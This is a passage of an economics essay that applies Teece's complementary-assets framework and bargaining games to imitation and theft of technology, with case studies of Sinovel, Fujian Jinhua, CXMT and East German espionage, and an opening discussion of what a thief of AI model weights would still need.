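Serving a model requires computers to answer users' questions, which an imitator can rent, and access to those users. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a company with its own web browser or messaging app can make its preferred model the default. The app would work without that model, but a model may depend heavily on the app to reach customers. This is the same one-way dependence as between container shipping and trucks, except that there are far fewer apps to choose from than trucks.

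Safety and governance assets are the hardest to classify. Any company can hire auditors, but safeguards and test results apply to a particular model, and regulators' trust takes time to earn. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that accountability assets, which help a company defend its AI's actions afterwards, often become cospecialised with the AI they support. This is plausible for a company selling to hospitals or banks, but an imitator who sells to less careful customers, or uses the model privately, may need few of these assets.

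Public benchmarks such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, are generic assets that an imitator can use for free. A developer's private tests are closer to specialised assets, because they reflect what its customers want and where its own models have failed.

A non-public dataset can be useful to several developers, so it does not depend on any one model. A model may depend on the dataset if there is no good substitute. But if the owner will license it to anyone who pays, the dataset counts as a generic asset.

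Data network effects are cospecialised by definition, since the feedback comes from people using the model and in turn improves it. Azoulay and colleagues thought in 2024 that it was too early to say whether these effects are strong enough to matter, partly because training on human feedback can make a model's answers less varied.

Most of an engineer's skills are useful at any AI company, but their knowledge of one company's code, data and past failures is worth much less elsewhere, and that company would struggle without it. An imitator could hire one engineer fairly quickly, but not a whole team that already knows how to work together on a particular system.

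An imitator who has stolen a model's weights needs fewer assets than its developer did, because the developer has already used the training compute, data and benchmarks to make the model. To sell it to the public, the imitator still needs chips, some capable engineers and a way to reach customers. The other assets become important when the imitator has to improve or replace the model.

The assets an innovation needs also depend on the market. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of AI models that predict the shapes of proteins. Much of the training data is public, and the users are scientists who need little help running a model. Soon after Google DeepMind produced AlphaFold, an academic group built its own model, RoseTTAFold.

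## How copying and scarce assets together divide the profit

RoseTTAFold's developers could follow AlphaFold quickly because most of what they needed besides the knowledge was easy to get. When an innovation needs a scarce asset, copying still hurts the innovator, but most of the gain may go to the asset's owner rather than the imitator.

Teece argues that knowledge earns nothing until somebody combines it with other assets to make and sell a product. If the knowledge is easy to copy, several firms will have it. If one of the other assets is scarce, those firms have to bid against each other for it, and the profit moves to its owner. Teece thinks that established firms with a complete monopoly over a specialised asset could take all the profit from an innovation that is easy to copy, though such monopolies are rare.

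If the technology is hard to copy, nobody else can bid for the asset. The innovator also has time to build or buy what it needs, or to correct a poor design, before imitators arrive.

Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel summarise the possible outcomes in a chart, which the table below simplifies.

| | Generic assets are enough | Specialised assets are needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to copy** | Customers get most of the value (a better mousetrap) | Owners of the assets get the largest share (the TiVo video recorder) |
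| **Hard to copy** | The innovator gets most of the value (chip designers that hire outside factories) | The innovator and the owners share the value (biotechnology drugs) |

Customers gain most from the mousetrap because anyone can copy it and hire a factory to make it, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of production.

In 1999 TiVo launched a recorder that stored television programmes on a hard drive. It combined familiar parts, so it was easy to reverse engineer. Cable and satellite companies could buy similar recorders from ordinary suppliers and rent them to their existing subscribers along with the television service. TiVo struggled to make a profit, but it later won patent settlements from AT&T, Verizon, Cisco and Google. According to Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, EMI also collected over $100 million in licence fees for the CT scanner. An innovator without the right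 assets can still recover some of the profit if courts enforce its patents.

### A bargaining game

A small bargaining game makes Teece's argument exact. It uses a branch of game theory that Brandenburger and Stuart (1996) applied to competition between firms in *Value-Based Business Strategy*. The method starts with how much each group of players could earn without the others. A division of the total is stable if no group could earn more on its own than the division gives its members. Economists call the set of stable divisions the core.

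Suppose an innovation is worth 100 when someone who knows how to make it works with the owner of the only suitable factory, and neither can earn anything alone. Any split of the 100 is then in the core, even 99 to 1, because neither player would gain by leaving. Winter similarly points out that a strong patent lets the innovator veto a deal but does not entitle it to the whole surplus.

The range of possible splits narrows if one of them can earn money without the other. If the owner could earn 60 by using the factory for another product, the owner must get at least 60 and the knower can get at most 40.

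Now go back to a factory with no other use, and let a second person learn how to make the product. The total is still 100, because there is only one factory, but the owner can now earn it with either knower. Call the knowers' shares *k*₁ and *k*₂ and the owner's share *a*. A stable division has to meet three conditions:

- *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *a* = 100, because the players divide the whole total.
- *k*₁ + *a* ≥ 100, or the first knower and the owner would leave together.
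- *k*₂ + *a* ≥ 100, or the second knower and the owner would leave together.

No share can be negative, since anyone can refuse a deal and get nothing. The first two conditions therefore imply that the second knower gets nothing, and the first and third imply that the first knower gets nothing, so the owner gets all 100. If the owner agreed to keep 70 and give the first knower 30, the second knower could offer to do the same work for 20. The knowers would keep undercutting each other until neither earned anything.

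The copying ruins the innovator here, but the person who copied gains nothing either.

If there are two rival factory owners and one knower, who needs only one factory, the same reasoning gives the knower all 100. MacDonald and Ryall (2004), in *How Do Value Creation and Competition Determine Whether a Firm Appropriates Value?*, analyse a more general version, in which several firms compete for the right to use an innovator's discovery.

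The result depends on how many players are on each side. Suppose there are two knowers, two factories and two separate markets worth 100 each, and each factory can supply one market. Every knower can pair with a factory owner, so the core again allows any split from all the profit for the knowers to all of it for the owners. If a third knower appears, one of the three will have no factory and will offer to work for almost nothing, so each owner gets 100. Copying tends to favour the owners because it can add knowers cheaply, while another factory costs money and takes time to build.

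So far the game has not included the customer, which is reasonable if only one firm can supply each market. When two firms can supply the same customer, they compete on price, so the customer has to be a player too.

Suppose an innovator and a thief each own a factory. The innovator can make the product for 40, and the thief can make it for 20. One buyer wants a single unit and values it at 100. The innovator and the buyer can create 60 of value together, which is 100 minus the production cost of 40. The thief and the buyer can create 80. All three together also create 80, because the thief would make the only unit.

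The thief and the buyer can create the whole 80 without the innovator, so the innovator gets nothing. The buyer must get at least 60, or the buyer and the innovator would do better by dealing with each other. That leaves at most 20 for the thief. The thief would sell at a price between 20 and 40, because the innovator could undercut any price above 40.

If the costs are reversed, so that the innovator's are lower, the thief gets nothing and the innovator gets at most 20. Before the theft, the innovator was the only seller and could have earned up to 80. If it had been earning the full 80, it would lose at least 60, all of which would go to the buyer. If the two firms have equal costs, the buyer gets everything.

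Brandenburger and Stuart define a firm's added value as the amount by which the total would fall if the firm left. They show that, under certain conditions, a firm cannot capture more than this. When the thief has the cheaper factory, the total would fall from 80 to 60 without the thief, so the thief's added value is 20. The innovator's added value is zero because someone else already knows how to make the product by the time the bargaining starts, even though the product would not exist without the innovator's research.

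The game assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs and can deal with anyone. In practice, customers may not have heard of the cheaper seller or may not trust it, in which case the innovator keeps some of its business. Two parties who know how to make the innovation could also agree to bargain jointly and recover part of the profit from the factory owner, but an innovator would find this hard to arrange with someone who had stolen from it.

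### When to own an asset and when to hire it

Teece's advice to innovators depends on whether they are likely to face rival bidders for the asset they need. If the technology is hard to copy and many firms can supply the asset, the innovator should contract with one of them. This saves the cost of building the asset, and the innovator can easily replace a supplier that fails. In the 1980s Union Carbide was moving toward such contracts for its petrochemical processes, which patents protected fairly well. It licensed the processes to other companies and offered to provide the engineering, construction and management.

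Contracts are riskier if the technology is easy to copy and the asset is specialised. The innovator has a reason to exaggerate the innovation's prospects because it needs the supplier to share the risk. The supplier may also learn the technology and become a rival. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel give the example of Genentech, a biotechnology firm that developed a form of human insulin for Eli Lilly to sell. Genentech later sued Lilly, accusing it of misusing materials Genentech had supplied.

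In these conditions Teece advises the innovator to own the assets that matter most, and to buy them before the innovation becomes public and their price rises. An innovator short of cash can buy a minority stake instead. It should not build an asset that imitators can build faster and more cheaply. Even if it makes all the right decisions, it may lose. In the 1960s, Dow Chemical began making rigid polyurethane foam, and many small firms with lower costs quickly copied it.

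Diet cola is the simplest case. Royal Crown was a small company, and its larger rivals, Coca-Cola and Pepsi, could easily make a cola without sugar. They already had the bottling plants, delivery trucks and space on shop shelves. Royal Crown could not have bought a comparable distribution system in the short time before they followed with their own diet colas.

Heart pacemakers were also easy to imitate. According to Teece, success soon depended on which firms had the easiest access to specialised marketing. A firm with a slightly better pacemaker but no sales force that heart doctors trusted would have been in much the same position as Royal Crown.

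IBM found another way to get the assets it needed for its personal computer (PC). Its designers had only a year, so they mostly used standard parts, plus a new Intel processor and an operating system that Microsoft adapted for the machine. IBM then published technical information that let other companies write software and make accessories for it. By mid-1983 there were at least 3,000 of these products, by IBM's estimate, and IBM had not paid to develop them or signed contracts for them. The other companies took the risk because IBM's name made it likely that the PC would become the industry standard and that shops would stock it. Teece suggests that the name was IBM's greatest cospecialised asset.

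When Teece wrote this, other manufacturers were already selling "clones" that ran the same software, but he thought IBM's return must still have been attractive. The later history illustrates the theory better than IBM's early success. IBM's design was easy to copy, and every company that copied it needed an operating system. Microsoft had licensed its system to IBM non-exclusively, so it could sell the same system to IBM's competitors. Microsoft kept its lead in operating systems for over 25 years, according to Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel. The PC makers were like the rival knowers in the game, and Microsoft was like the factory owner.

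### What the tests found

Most tests of the framework look at how firms bring their inventions to market. A start-up can compete with established firms, or it can cooperate with them by licensing its technology, forming a joint venture or selling itself. If Teece is right, start-ups should cooperate more when their technology is well protected, because they can safely show it to a partner. They should also cooperate more when the assets they need would be expensive to build.

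*When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (Gans, Hsu and Stern, 2000; final version 2002) tested both predictions by surveying companies that had received venture capital and companies that had won federal research grants for small businesses. According to a summary in *Recent Reports & Studies* by SSTI, an American economic development organisation, the final sample had 118 start-ups, a third of which had cooperated. Start-ups with intellectual property protection were 23% more likely to cooperate than those without patents. Start-ups with little or no control over production assets were 18.4% more likely to cooperate.

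These results support Teece, but every company in the sample had already brought a technology to market, so the study leaves out start-ups that failed. Firms run by their founders were also more likely to keep control of their technology, even when this meant lower profits, so a firm's choice does not always show which option would have been most profitable.

Hsu (2000), in *Do Venture Capitalists Affect Commercialization Strategies at Start-ups?*, compared venture-backed projects with grant-funded ones and found that venture capital made cooperation more likely. Neither kind of funding changes how well patents protect a technology or which assets it needs. One explanation is that venture capitalists know people at established firms and can introduce the start-up to possible partners. Teece's two variables may therefore matter less if the innovator and the owner of the asset never meet.

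The drug industry fits the prediction that innovators and asset owners will share the profit when both are hard to replace. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel report that established drug companies developed none of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs of 2001 but marketed about half of them. The drug companies had the factories, regulatory experience and sales forces that the biotechnology firms lacked. However, a study of 325 biotechnology firms and 2,565 alliances found that the firms relied less on partners as they grew and could afford to develop and sell drugs themselves.

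*Profiting from enabling technologies?*, by Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, including Teece (2021), is the largest test. It uses a survey of inventors and other data to examine whether the owners of 7,290 patented inventions had licensed or sold them, used them in their own products, or done both.

For inventions with a narrow range of uses, the results were in the direction that Teece predicted. When the firm lacked complementary assets, a typical increase in the strength of protection (one standard deviation) raised the probability of licensing or selling the invention by about 1.9 percentage points and lowered the probability of using it in the firm's own products by about 2.1 points. Having complementary assets had a much larger effect, raising the probability of use in the firm's own products by about 15 or 16 points. The comparison is rough, because it sets a moderate change in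 protection against the difference between having the assets and lacking them. In a survey of American inventors, Jung and Walsh (2011, *Organizational paths of commercializing patented inventions*) also found that firms with complementary assets were more likely to commercialise an invention themselves.

More surprisingly, when protection was weak, firms with complementary assets were also about 6 points more likely to license or sell a narrow invention. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a firm can bargain harder with buyers if it can make the product itself. This is consistent with the game, in which a player with a good alternative can insist on a larger share.

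Teece's theory has been tested better on what firms do than on what they earn. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel describe a 2008 study by Ceccagnoli in which strong patent protection and ownership of specialised assets were each associated with a substantially higher stock market value for a firm's research. An earlier study by Arora and Ceccagnoli suggests that when patents are strong, firms that own specialised assets lose some bargaining power to the owners of the technology. Both findings agree with Teece, but neither study directly measured how an innovator, its imitators and an asset owner divided the money from one innovation.

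### Gaining from imitation

Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier (2006) argue in *Benefiting from innovation* that an innovator can sometimes profit from imitation by investing in assets whose value will rise as the innovation spreads. Suppose a company invents a battery that uses a rare metal and buys $50 million of the metal before announcing the invention. If imitators rush to make the battery and the price of the metal doubles, the company gains $50 million even if it sells no batteries.

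Teece had already suggested buying assets early or signing contracts to buy them later at a fixed price. Winter adds that the innovator's gain could in theory exceed the innovation's total benefit to society, leaving everyone else worse off. But the strategy is hard to carry out because, as Teece points out, most complementary assets have no market in such contracts, and the innovator needs enough cash to buy a large amount of the asset before anyone guesses why.

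This objection extends Teece's theory without contradicting it. An innovator that has bought the only suitable factory is the owner in the bargaining game, and it will still get the profit if others learn to make the product. The same is true of an owner who had nothing to do with the innovation. If someone steals the technology and bids for the factory, its owner gains from the theft.

This may be why Tesla opened its patents. IBM had done something similar in the mid-2000s, when it promised not to enforce its patents against developers of open source software, which anyone may use and modify. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel report that the policy led start-ups to introduce more open source products. IBM could hope to earn money from consulting and related software, but the study did not measure IBM's profits.

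### Platforms and enabling technologies

Teece has revised the framework twice. The 1986 paper covered a single product that was already worth selling, and did not cover why so many inventions never reach the market. In 2006 Teece extended the framework to products that combine many inventions and to network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

The 2018 revision gives more attention to platforms, which are products that other companies build on, as app developers do with a phone's operating system. A platform's owner needs those companies but does not want any of them to become a bottleneck. It can avoid this by attracting many of them and letting them compete, as IBM did with software for the PC but not with the operating system.

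A firm can therefore change the number of asset owners it has to bargain with. *Biform Games* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 2004) models this as a game in which firms first make strategic moves that shape the competition and then bargain over the value. Bringing in new companies does not always help the firm that invites them. MacDonald and Ryall, in *Do new entrants sustain, destroy, or create guaranteed profitability?*, find that a newcomer may give an existing firm new alternatives, which raises the minimum profit that competition guarantees it, but may also create extra value, which tends to weaken competition and lower that minimum.

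Enabling technologies, which keep improving and have uses in many industries, are a more serious problem for the original framework. The laser had no obvious application when scientists invented it around 1960, but it is now used in supermarket checkouts, hospitals and weapons. Teece counts artificial intelligence as an enabling technology, as do Gambardella and colleagues.

An enabling technology can be very valuable, but its inventor may struggle to capture much of that value. A patent may not cover uses that nobody has thought of yet. The inventor also cannot watch for infringement in every industry and is unlikely to own the complementary assets that each one requires. Gambardella and colleagues add that a technology designed for many uses costs more to develop and may work less well in each of them. For instance, a laser suitable for both industrial drilling and skin treatment tends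 to be less finely tuned to either job than a specialised laser.

In 1990 Echelon, a Silicon Valley start-up, launched LonWorks, a networking technology for automated systems in buildings, factories, homes and transport. Tens of millions of devices came to use its standards, but Echelon did not have the assets it needed in all these industries. Another company bought Echelon in 2018 for $45 million.

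The survey of inventions also suggests that enabling technologies are different. For firms without complementary assets, stronger protection had no statistically significant effect on whether they licensed an enabling technology or used it themselves. But having complementary assets still made firms about 17 percentage points more likely to use the technology in their own products. For these technologies, the evidence therefore supports Teece's point about assets better than the point about legal protection.

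Teece concludes that private companies will invest too little in enabling technologies without government support, because their inventors typically capture only a tiny share of the benefits. Winter's analysis suggests that a small share is sometimes enough. An inventor who captures 2% of a $10 billion benefit earns $200 million, which would justify spending $100 million on research. But some projects that would benefit society will still not go ahead, because the inventor's share would not cover the cost.

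An enabling technology also gives an imitator more places to compete. The innovator may own the best distribution in one industry and none in another. An imitator with assets in the second industry could succeed there even if it had no chance in the first.

### Moving faster instead of keeping control

A later criticism is that the framework gives too little weight to how start-ups can profit by moving quickly. In *Endogenous Appropriability*, Gans and Stern (2017) describe a start-up's choice between control, which includes obtaining formal intellectual property rights, and execution, which means concentrating on running the business and getting ahead of competitors.

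Time spent establishing control leaves a start-up less time for execution. Ching, Gans and Stern (2018), in *Control Versus Execution*, point out that establishing control delays a product's launch, while investing in execution lets the firm advance faster than its rivals. A start-up that waits for patents may enter the market with good legal protection but no customers, while one that launches at once may be easy to copy but have time to improve the product and win customers before anyone copies it.

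Teece always regarded timing as important, and a start-up that moves quickly may be building complementary assets such as a sales force and a reputation. The criticism still changes the practical advice for a start-up with weak patents and few assets. Teece's original analysis could lead it to conclude that it should find a partner or expect to lose, but Ching and colleagues offer another option if it can keep improving faster than others can copy it.

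## When the imitator is a thief

A start-up that relies on speed assumes that copying takes time, but theft can make copying much faster. Lawful imitation was slow and expensive in Mansfield's study, partly because the imitators had to work out what the innovator already knew. Someone who steals the designs, test results and factory settings can skip much of this work. If the files also record failed experiments, the thief can avoid repeating them.

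But the stolen knowledge may have gaps. Thieves take what they can reach, which might be last year's version or only the part that one employee worked on. Stolen files also leave out the engineers' tacit knowledge of how to use them. A licensee can ask the innovator for help, and the innovator has a reason to give it if royalties depend on the licensee's success. A thief whose factory makes defective products can't get that help, and won't receive corrections or the next version.

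Other companies may also refuse to deal with a thief. A supplier may stop selling machines to it because the law forbids the sale or because the innovator is a more important customer, and a partner may worry about a lawsuit. Courts can fine the thief, award damages or forbid it to sell the product, but only where they have some power over the thief or its customers. A lawful imitator may have to fight a patent suit, but it can tell suppliers and partners where its technology came from.

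### A condition for profitable theft

A simple formula puts these effects together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real theft.

profit = *q*(*p* − *c*) − *F* − *L*

- *q* is the number of units that the thief's scarcest asset allows it to make and sell.
- *p* is the price of a unit, and *c* is what the thief spends to produce one, including a market rent for any assets it already owns.
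- *F* is the cost of completing the stolen knowledge, for example by hiring engineers and running tests.
- *L* is the expected penalty, so a 10% chance of losing 500 counts as 50.

| | *q* | *p* | *c* | *F* | *L* | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with plenty of the scarce asset | 100 | 10 | 6 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| Thief with little of it | 20 | 10 | 6 | 100 | 50 | −70 |
| Thief in a price war | 100 | 7.5 | 6 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
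| Lawful imitator | 100 | 10 | 6 | 300 | 0 | 100 |
| Thief whom some suppliers refuse | 60 | 10 | 6 | 100 | 50 | 90 |

With a margin of 4 per unit, the thief needs to sell 37.5 units to cover *F* and *L*. A thief that can make only 20 units earns 80, so after the expected penalty of 50 it profits only if it can complete the knowledge for less than 30.

The last two rows compare a thief with a lawful imitator that spends 300 on its own research. The thief spends 200 less on knowledge but faces 50 in expected penalties, so it should come out 150 ahead. But if suppliers' refusals cut its output from 100 units to 60, it loses 160 in margin and ends up 10 worse off than if it had done the research.

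The formula leaves out some complications. Damages often rise with the thief's sales, which makes them more like an addition to *c* than a fixed penalty. A court order that forbids sales reduces *q*. The thief also has to spend *F* before it knows whether the technology will work. Suppose the thief in the first row has an even chance of success and risks the penalty only if it sells something. Its expected profit is then half of 350, minus 100, which is 75 rather than 250.

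### Sinovel already had the turbines

Sinovel Wind Group, a Chinese company, made, sold and serviced wind turbines. AMSC, an American company formerly called American Superconductor, sold Sinovel the software and equipment that regulated the flow of electricity from the turbines to the grid. One of AMSC's products kept a turbine running when the voltage on the grid briefly dropped.

In 2011 Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, the head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to bring the software with him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*, Karabasevic secretly downloaded the source code on 7 March from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. Source code is the form of a program that programmers write and edit, so a company that has it can adapt the program to new machines. Sinovel then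 installed software made from the stolen code in several turbines in Massachusetts.

A Wisconsin jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018 of conspiracy, trade secret theft and wire fraud. Prosecutors had also charged Karabasevic and two Sinovel employees, but the three lived outside the United States and the verdict covered only the company.

Sinovel needed very little besides the code. It already had factories, customers and service staff, and by hiring Karabasevic it got someone who understood AMSC's technology. It was like the factory's owner in the bargaining game, who can keep the full 100 instead of sharing it with the innovator after learning how to make the product.

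The penalty was small compared with the payments Sinovel avoided. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin* describes the 2013 indictment, which alleged that Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had agreed to buy over $700 million more. In July 2018 the court imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million. Sinovel also agreed in a settlement to pay AMSC $57.5 million, and it owed other victims $850,000, according to the department's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. The total, about $60 million, came seven years after the theft and was less than the alleged debt for goods Sinovel had already received.

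The public court statements do not give Sinovel's profit from the theft. We cannot infer that it was $740 million, because most of the $800 million was for future products and services, which Sinovel now had to make itself, buy elsewhere or do without. AMSC's losses do not measure Sinovel's gain either, because some of them benefited nobody. The court put those losses above $550 million, and trial evidence showed that AMSC's shareholders lost more than $1 billion and that almost 700 people, over half its staff, lost their jobs.

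Sinovel also took a risk by selling turbines in the United States, where the courts protected AMSC. The American builders and operators of the Massachusetts turbines cooperated with the investigation. If Sinovel had used the stolen code only in China, American prosecutors would have had a harder time collecting evidence and perhaps no way to force the company to pay.

### Jinhua lost its suppliers

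Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company founded in 2016, had a factory but no technology of its own. It wanted to make dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer or phone is working on. Its partner was United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese company that manufactured other firms' chip designs. UMC had no DRAM experience either, so it hired three people from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American memory maker.

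The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* describes what UMC later admitted. Two of the new employees brought confidential Micron files with them. After UMC's computer department found Micron material on one of their machines, a senior manager approved two laptops that were not connected to the company's network, so that staff could keep using the files unnoticed. One employee used a Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules, which set limits such as how close together the parts of a chip can be. When the Taiwanese authorities searched UMC's offices, employees hid a laptop, papers and storage drives. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and accepted a $60 million fine.

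By then Jinhua had lost far more. In October 2018 the American government put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) said that officials would refuse these licences by default. One reason it gave was that Jinhua's likely use of American technology threatened the long-term survival of American suppliers of memory chips for military systems. The United States now also uses export controls to limit the sale of AI chips.

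Caixin's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), a Bloomberg report, describes the effect on Jinhua's $6 billion plant. Staff of Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, left on the day of the announcement. Two other American suppliers recalled their engineers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon, left within days and abandoned work on a second assembly line. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* later reported that more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent had returned to Taiwan. It also reported that Jinhua would stop production by March 2019 as its imported materials ran out.

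Jinhua's pilot line was producing about 5,000 usable wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month, and the company had planned to reach 60,000. In the invented example, a thief that expected to sell 100 units but got stuck at the same fraction of its plan would sell about 8 and lose about 117 instead of earning 250. Jinhua did worse because it could not keep even the pilot line going.

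In February 2024, however, a federal judge in San Francisco found Jinhua not guilty of economic espionage and other charges after a trial without a jury, as Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024) reports. The judge ruled that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. The acquittal does not contradict UMC's guilty plea, since UMC could have stolen the files even if prosecutors could not prove that Jinhua took part. Micron had sued both companies in 2017, and Global Times reports that Micron announced a global settlement in December 2023.

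The acquittal came more than five years after the export ban. Anyone who sued or prosecuted Jinhua had to prove their case, while the Commerce Department needed only to decide that Jinhua posed a significant risk to American interests. So a firm that considers stealing technology should worry about losing suppliers even if it expects to win in court, and so should a firm that has stolen nothing.

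We cannot tell whether Jinhua would have succeeded without the ban. It had not reached full production, and it was competing with two other new Chinese memory companies for the same small group of experienced engineers. It had once planned to recruit a third of its staff from Taiwan.

The plant may have been worth more than the memory technology. Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* relays a Nikkei Asia report that engineers from the Chinese technology company Huawei were helping Jinhua restart and make logic chips, which do calculations instead of storing data. If the report is right, Huawei, which had knowledge of its own, found a use for the buildings and machines, while the DRAM designs were of no use on the new line. State ownership may also have let Jinhua survive losses that would have closed a private firm.

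### CXMT had the money and the machines

In November 2018, two Samsung Securities analysts wrote that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and another new memory maker, in the Chinese city of Hefei, to be forced out of the market. The Hefei company, now called ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), survived. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 50.8 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), over eight times as much as a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026).

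South Korean courts have convicted two former Samsung employees of helping CXMT obtain or use Samsung's process for making 18-nanometre DRAM. One of them, Kim, headed CXMT's first development team. After the Supreme Court sent the case back for retrial, the Seoul High Court sentenced Kim in April 2026 to six years and four months in prison (Miami Herald, *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*).

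The other, Jeon, had spent 28 years at Samsung and handled equipment investment for CXMT. In April 2026 a court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison. On 22 October an appeal court cut this to five, because Jeon had not worked directly on developing the chips and had testified in related cases. Either side then had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to 이 (2026) in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, a report from the South Korean news site ZDNet Korea.

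These convictions are of individuals, not of CXMT. Yang (2026) writes in *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment in April. Prosecutors indicted ten people in 2025, including Jeon, and most of the others deny knowing that anyone had stolen Samsung's technology.

The disputed knowledge is a recipe that lists which machines to use, in which order and under what conditions. Jeon testified that CXMT's first version was poor. Investigators say that Park, a former Samsung engineer, copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages before leaving in 2016, and that CXMT completed its recipe quickly after Park arrived. Park is in hiding in China, so no court has tested this accusation against Park directly. Prosecutors told the appeal court that the recipe grew from 536 steps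 to 615 after CXMT hired an expert in ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

The defendants say that former Samsung engineers pooled what they remembered and developed the process from their own experience. Jeon used to agree that engineers could reconstruct the recipe from memory, but on appeal called this impossible. By then Jeon was confessing and hoping for a lighter sentence, so the later statement is not neutral evidence. Still, it is plausible that nobody could remember the exact settings for 615 steps, and equally plausible that 12 handwritten pages would have been of little use to people who had never run the process. If the prosecutors are right, CXMT had both the notes and experienced engineers, and it apparently paid the engineers well. 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, which retells a newspaper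 investigation, reports that CXMT offered Korean engineers at least twice their previous pay after tax. Prosecutors say that three members of a later development team each received between 1.5 billion and 3 billion won over four to six years.

Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion at 2026 exchange rates) on developing the process. Ten engineers at 3 billion won each would cost less than 2% of that. CXMT's total cost was higher, since it also had to pay for its own tests, spoiled wafers and other staff, but a company might still find it cheaper to hire a rival's engineers than to repeat the research.

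In 2018 CXMT ordered about 1.5 trillion won of machines at once, enough for the whole production line it planned. Jeon testified that a company would do this only with a recipe it knew would work, and that the order left Jeon certain the recipe was Samsung's. This is one witness's inference, and a state-backed company might gamble on a less certain recipe. Still, a proven recipe reduces the risk of investing in specialised assets, so stolen knowledge can make it easier for a thief to buy the complementary assets as well as to use them.

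CXMT placed this order the year Jinhua lost its suppliers. Both companies had public backing and new factories, so access to equipment is an obvious reason why one succeeded and the other did not. CXMT may also have had better engineers.

Even with money, machines and experienced staff, CXMT needed years. According to 채, it began mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023, seven years after Samsung had developed the process and Park had allegedly copied it. This made CXMT the fourth company in the world to make such chips and the first in China. A private firm that needed a quick return would probably not have been interested in a theft that took this long to pay off.

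Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone. That figure comes from one side of the case and measures Samsung's lost sales, not CXMT's profit. CXMT's 2026 revenue is also weak evidence of what the recipe was worth, because by then the company had spent about ten years investing and developing its own products. The case supports the narrower conclusion that a well-equipped company can build a large business after obtaining a rival's technology.

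The risk of punishment fell mainly on the employees. Jeon admitted that CXMT's security rules required staff to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols by phone if the authorities arrested them or stopped them from travelling. Some joined through a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up. Investigators discovered the alleged theft only in 2022, when they searched a server in a different case and found photographs of Samsung's recipe in a presentation. In the formula, *L* can be small for a company even when its employees go to prison, although the company may have to pay them more to accept that risk.

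### East Germany's spies

Court cases are a biased sample of thefts because they include only those that somebody discovered and thought worth prosecuting. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) uses unusually complete records from the thief's side, those of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which logged the information its informants sent from 1970 to 1989.

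Glitz and Meyersson matched the scientific and technical information to the industries that could use it. They then compared the flow of information to each industry with the gap between West and East Germany in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If espionage worked, the gap should have narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information for their size.

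By one estimate, the average productivity gap between West and East Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War without East German espionage. A small number of high-quality reports produced most of the benefit. Espionage still appeared to narrow the gap after accounting for other ways in which technology might have reached East Germany.

The main doubt is whether the stolen information caused the improvement. East German planners may have sent spies after technology for industries they already intended to favour with money and skilled workers. Those industries would then have improved faster anyway. Comparing industries over time reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it.

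The benefit was greatest in industries that were already closer to the West German level, as one would expect if stolen knowledge needs complementary assets. An electronics factory with good engineers and nearly modern equipment can use a Western circuit design, while a factory 20 years behind may be unable to make any of the parts. The evidence is indirect, because Glitz and Meyersson measured how far behind an industry was, not its machines or engineers. An industry near the frontier might also have benefited more because its managers knew which secrets to ask for.

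The study is also weak evidence about a thief who starts with nothing. East Germany had working factories in all of these industries, and productivity measures how much more they could make with the labour and capital they had. In the formula, espionage reduced *c* or improved the product for a producer that already had a large *q*. Higher productivity is also not the same as profit, since East German firms did not operate in a free market and the estimate does not subtract the cost of running the spies.

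East Germany remained far behind the West despite almost two decades of espionage on this scale. The stolen information narrowed the gap, but it didn't make up for the better machines, suppliers and incentives that West German firms had.

### Has anyone stolen a leading AI model?

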